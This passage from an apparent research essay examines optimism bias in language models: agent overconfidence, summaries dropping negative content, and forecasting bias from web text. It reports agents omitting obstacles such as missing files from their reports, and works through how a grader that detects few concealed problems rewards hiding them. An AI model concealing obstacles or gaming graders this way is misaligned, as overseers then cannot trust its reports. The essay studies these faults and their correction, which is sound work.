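The judges' checklist covered changes in facts, qualifications, frequency and cause. It helped a great deal, but the audit did not test whether it also led them to reject faithful paraphrases. In one case DeepSeek identified a change from "often" to "always", classed it as minor, and approved the passage. The audit measures how well models catch planted errors, not how often ordinary rewriting introduces errors.

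It is less clear whether summaries lose more negative content than positive. The rewriting chains described earlier lost both positive and negative details. A direct test would list the good and bad points in news stories, medical reports or product reviews and count how many of each remain in the summaries. If a review makes five compliments and five complaints, a summary that keeps four compliments and two complaints has lost negative content selectively, while one that keeps two of each has preserved the review's balance.

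### Agents that leave out obstacles

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as programming with little supervision, have to report on their own work and are often too confident about it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked coding agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model tested overestimated its success on 1,140 short Python tasks, though newer Claude models tended to overestimate less.

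The problem persists in more recent models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13–15 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38–41. On the harder of two sets of tasks, all the models lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell by more.

An agent can be overconfident in this way without being optimistic. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small agent that succeeded on 20% of household tasks in a simulated environment. When it always chose its most likely answer, it put its chance of success at exactly 50% at the start of every task in a trial of 64. That estimate is 30 points too high, but it looks more like a default answer than optimism. The wording of the prompt also matters, and Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated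 estimates when they told the agent to look for bugs in the work.

An agent can also fail to mention problems, such as never finding a file it needed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models disclosed such problems less often than GPT-6 Astra in two of its tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much less common.

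Task rewards could produce this behaviour without favouring cheerful language. Suppose an automatic grader gives 1 point for a report of finished work, whether it reads "Migration complete" or "All done, and it went brilliantly!" It gives half a point for a report that discloses a missing file, and nothing if it detects a concealed problem. If the grader detects a share *q* of concealed problems, an agent that hides one scores 1 − *q* points on average. Hiding a problem therefore scores higher than disclosing it whenever the grader detects fewer than half of them, and training on these rewards would teach the agent to leave obstacles out.

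Teaching the agent to write plainly should make it more candid if tone is the cause, but would have no effect if rewards are. In that case, developers would have to reward disclosure more or catch more concealment. OpenAI's success with extra instructions doesn't show which is the cause, since an explicit request to report obstacles could work in either case.

### Could upbeat training text cause these faults?

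Nearly all of these tests used tuned models, and none varied how upbeat the training text was. They show faults that a successor model might have, but not whether its training text would cause them. The matched-corpus experiment proposed earlier would test that directly.

Positive bias in web text would most plausibly distort a model's forecasts through missing accounts of failure. Suppose 400 of 1,000 negotiations fail, and people write about every success but only 60% of the failures. The web then has 600 accounts of success and 240 of failure, so 29% of the accounts describe a failure, compared with 40% of the negotiations. A model that learned its base rate (the general frequency of an outcome) by counting accounts would be 11 points too optimistic, like the model in the Brier example. *Eliciting Uncertainty in Chain-of-Thought* raises a similar possibility, that biased data leads models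 to underestimate harmful outcomes.

In this example the bias comes entirely from human reporting habits. AI-written text would add to it only by removing failures from the record. If models wrote 24% of the failure accounts, and half of those no longer mentioned the failure, 211 failure accounts would remain and the share would fall from 29% to about 26%. If the models kept every failure but described it warmly, the share would not change, so omission matters more than tone for forecasts.

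Some evidence suggests that people had this bias before chatbots. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that traders on online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. Spiro argues that models inherited their forecasting biases from human text, because human errors on Metaculus before ChatGPT followed a similar pattern across subjects to the models' errors (a correlation of 0.87). That correlation is based on only five subject categories and narrowly misses statistical significance.

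Spiro also found that the three models' errors had a correlation of 0.77, and listed overlapping training data as a possible reason. But each error is a forecast minus an outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If 40% of questions resolve "yes", two models that picked probabilities between 0 and 1 at random would have errors with a correlation of about 0.74. The 0.77 correlation is therefore hardly any evidence of shared biases.

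Other evidence suggests that the corpus does not fully determine a model's forecasting habits. *OptimismBench* compared base and chat versions of 11 models, measuring whether each overestimates the likelihood of the events it is asked about. The base versions' scores ranged from −34 to +16. Tuning raised the score of every Llama model by 15 to 41 points and lowered that of every Qwen model by 6 to 16. Many of the Llama base models' answers were unusable, but the shifts are large enough to suggest that tuning can outweigh a bias of a few points from the corpus.

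A model can also use better evidence than a count of stories. Its corpus may include the statistic that 40% of such negotiations fail, and when Cho and Koshiyama put a frequency in the question, every model repeated it accurately. Some web text is also negative. News headlines have grown more so, and a model that counted news stories might therefore expect too many disasters.

When outcomes are recorded, developers can correct a biased forecast directly. In the negotiation example, multiplying the odds of failure by 1.63 raises the forecast from 29% to 40%. Sicilia and colleagues learned a similar correction from about 250 conversations with known outcomes, and it improved GPT-4's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.211. They also trained smaller models on real outcomes. Zephyr's bias on negative outcomes shrank from −10.6 points to between 0.2 and 1.5, depending on the method. However, its bias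 across all outcomes grew from 1.8 points too high to between 7 and 9 points too low. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applies the same idea to agents, using a reward based on the Brier score.

Such corrections may lower the Brier score only slightly even when they remove a sizable bias. In *Crowds Believe in You*, a correction learned from past markets lowered the score on later ones by 0.0021, or 1.5%. By the earlier formula, removing a constant bias of nearly five percentage points would lower it by about the same amount.

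Omissions are harder to correct than biased forecasts. A negotiation succeeds or fails, and anyone can compare the result with the forecast. When a summary drops a complaint or an agent doesn't mention a missing file, no later event reveals it, so a developer who wants to train against omissions has to check each summary against its source, or each agent's report against the record of its actions.
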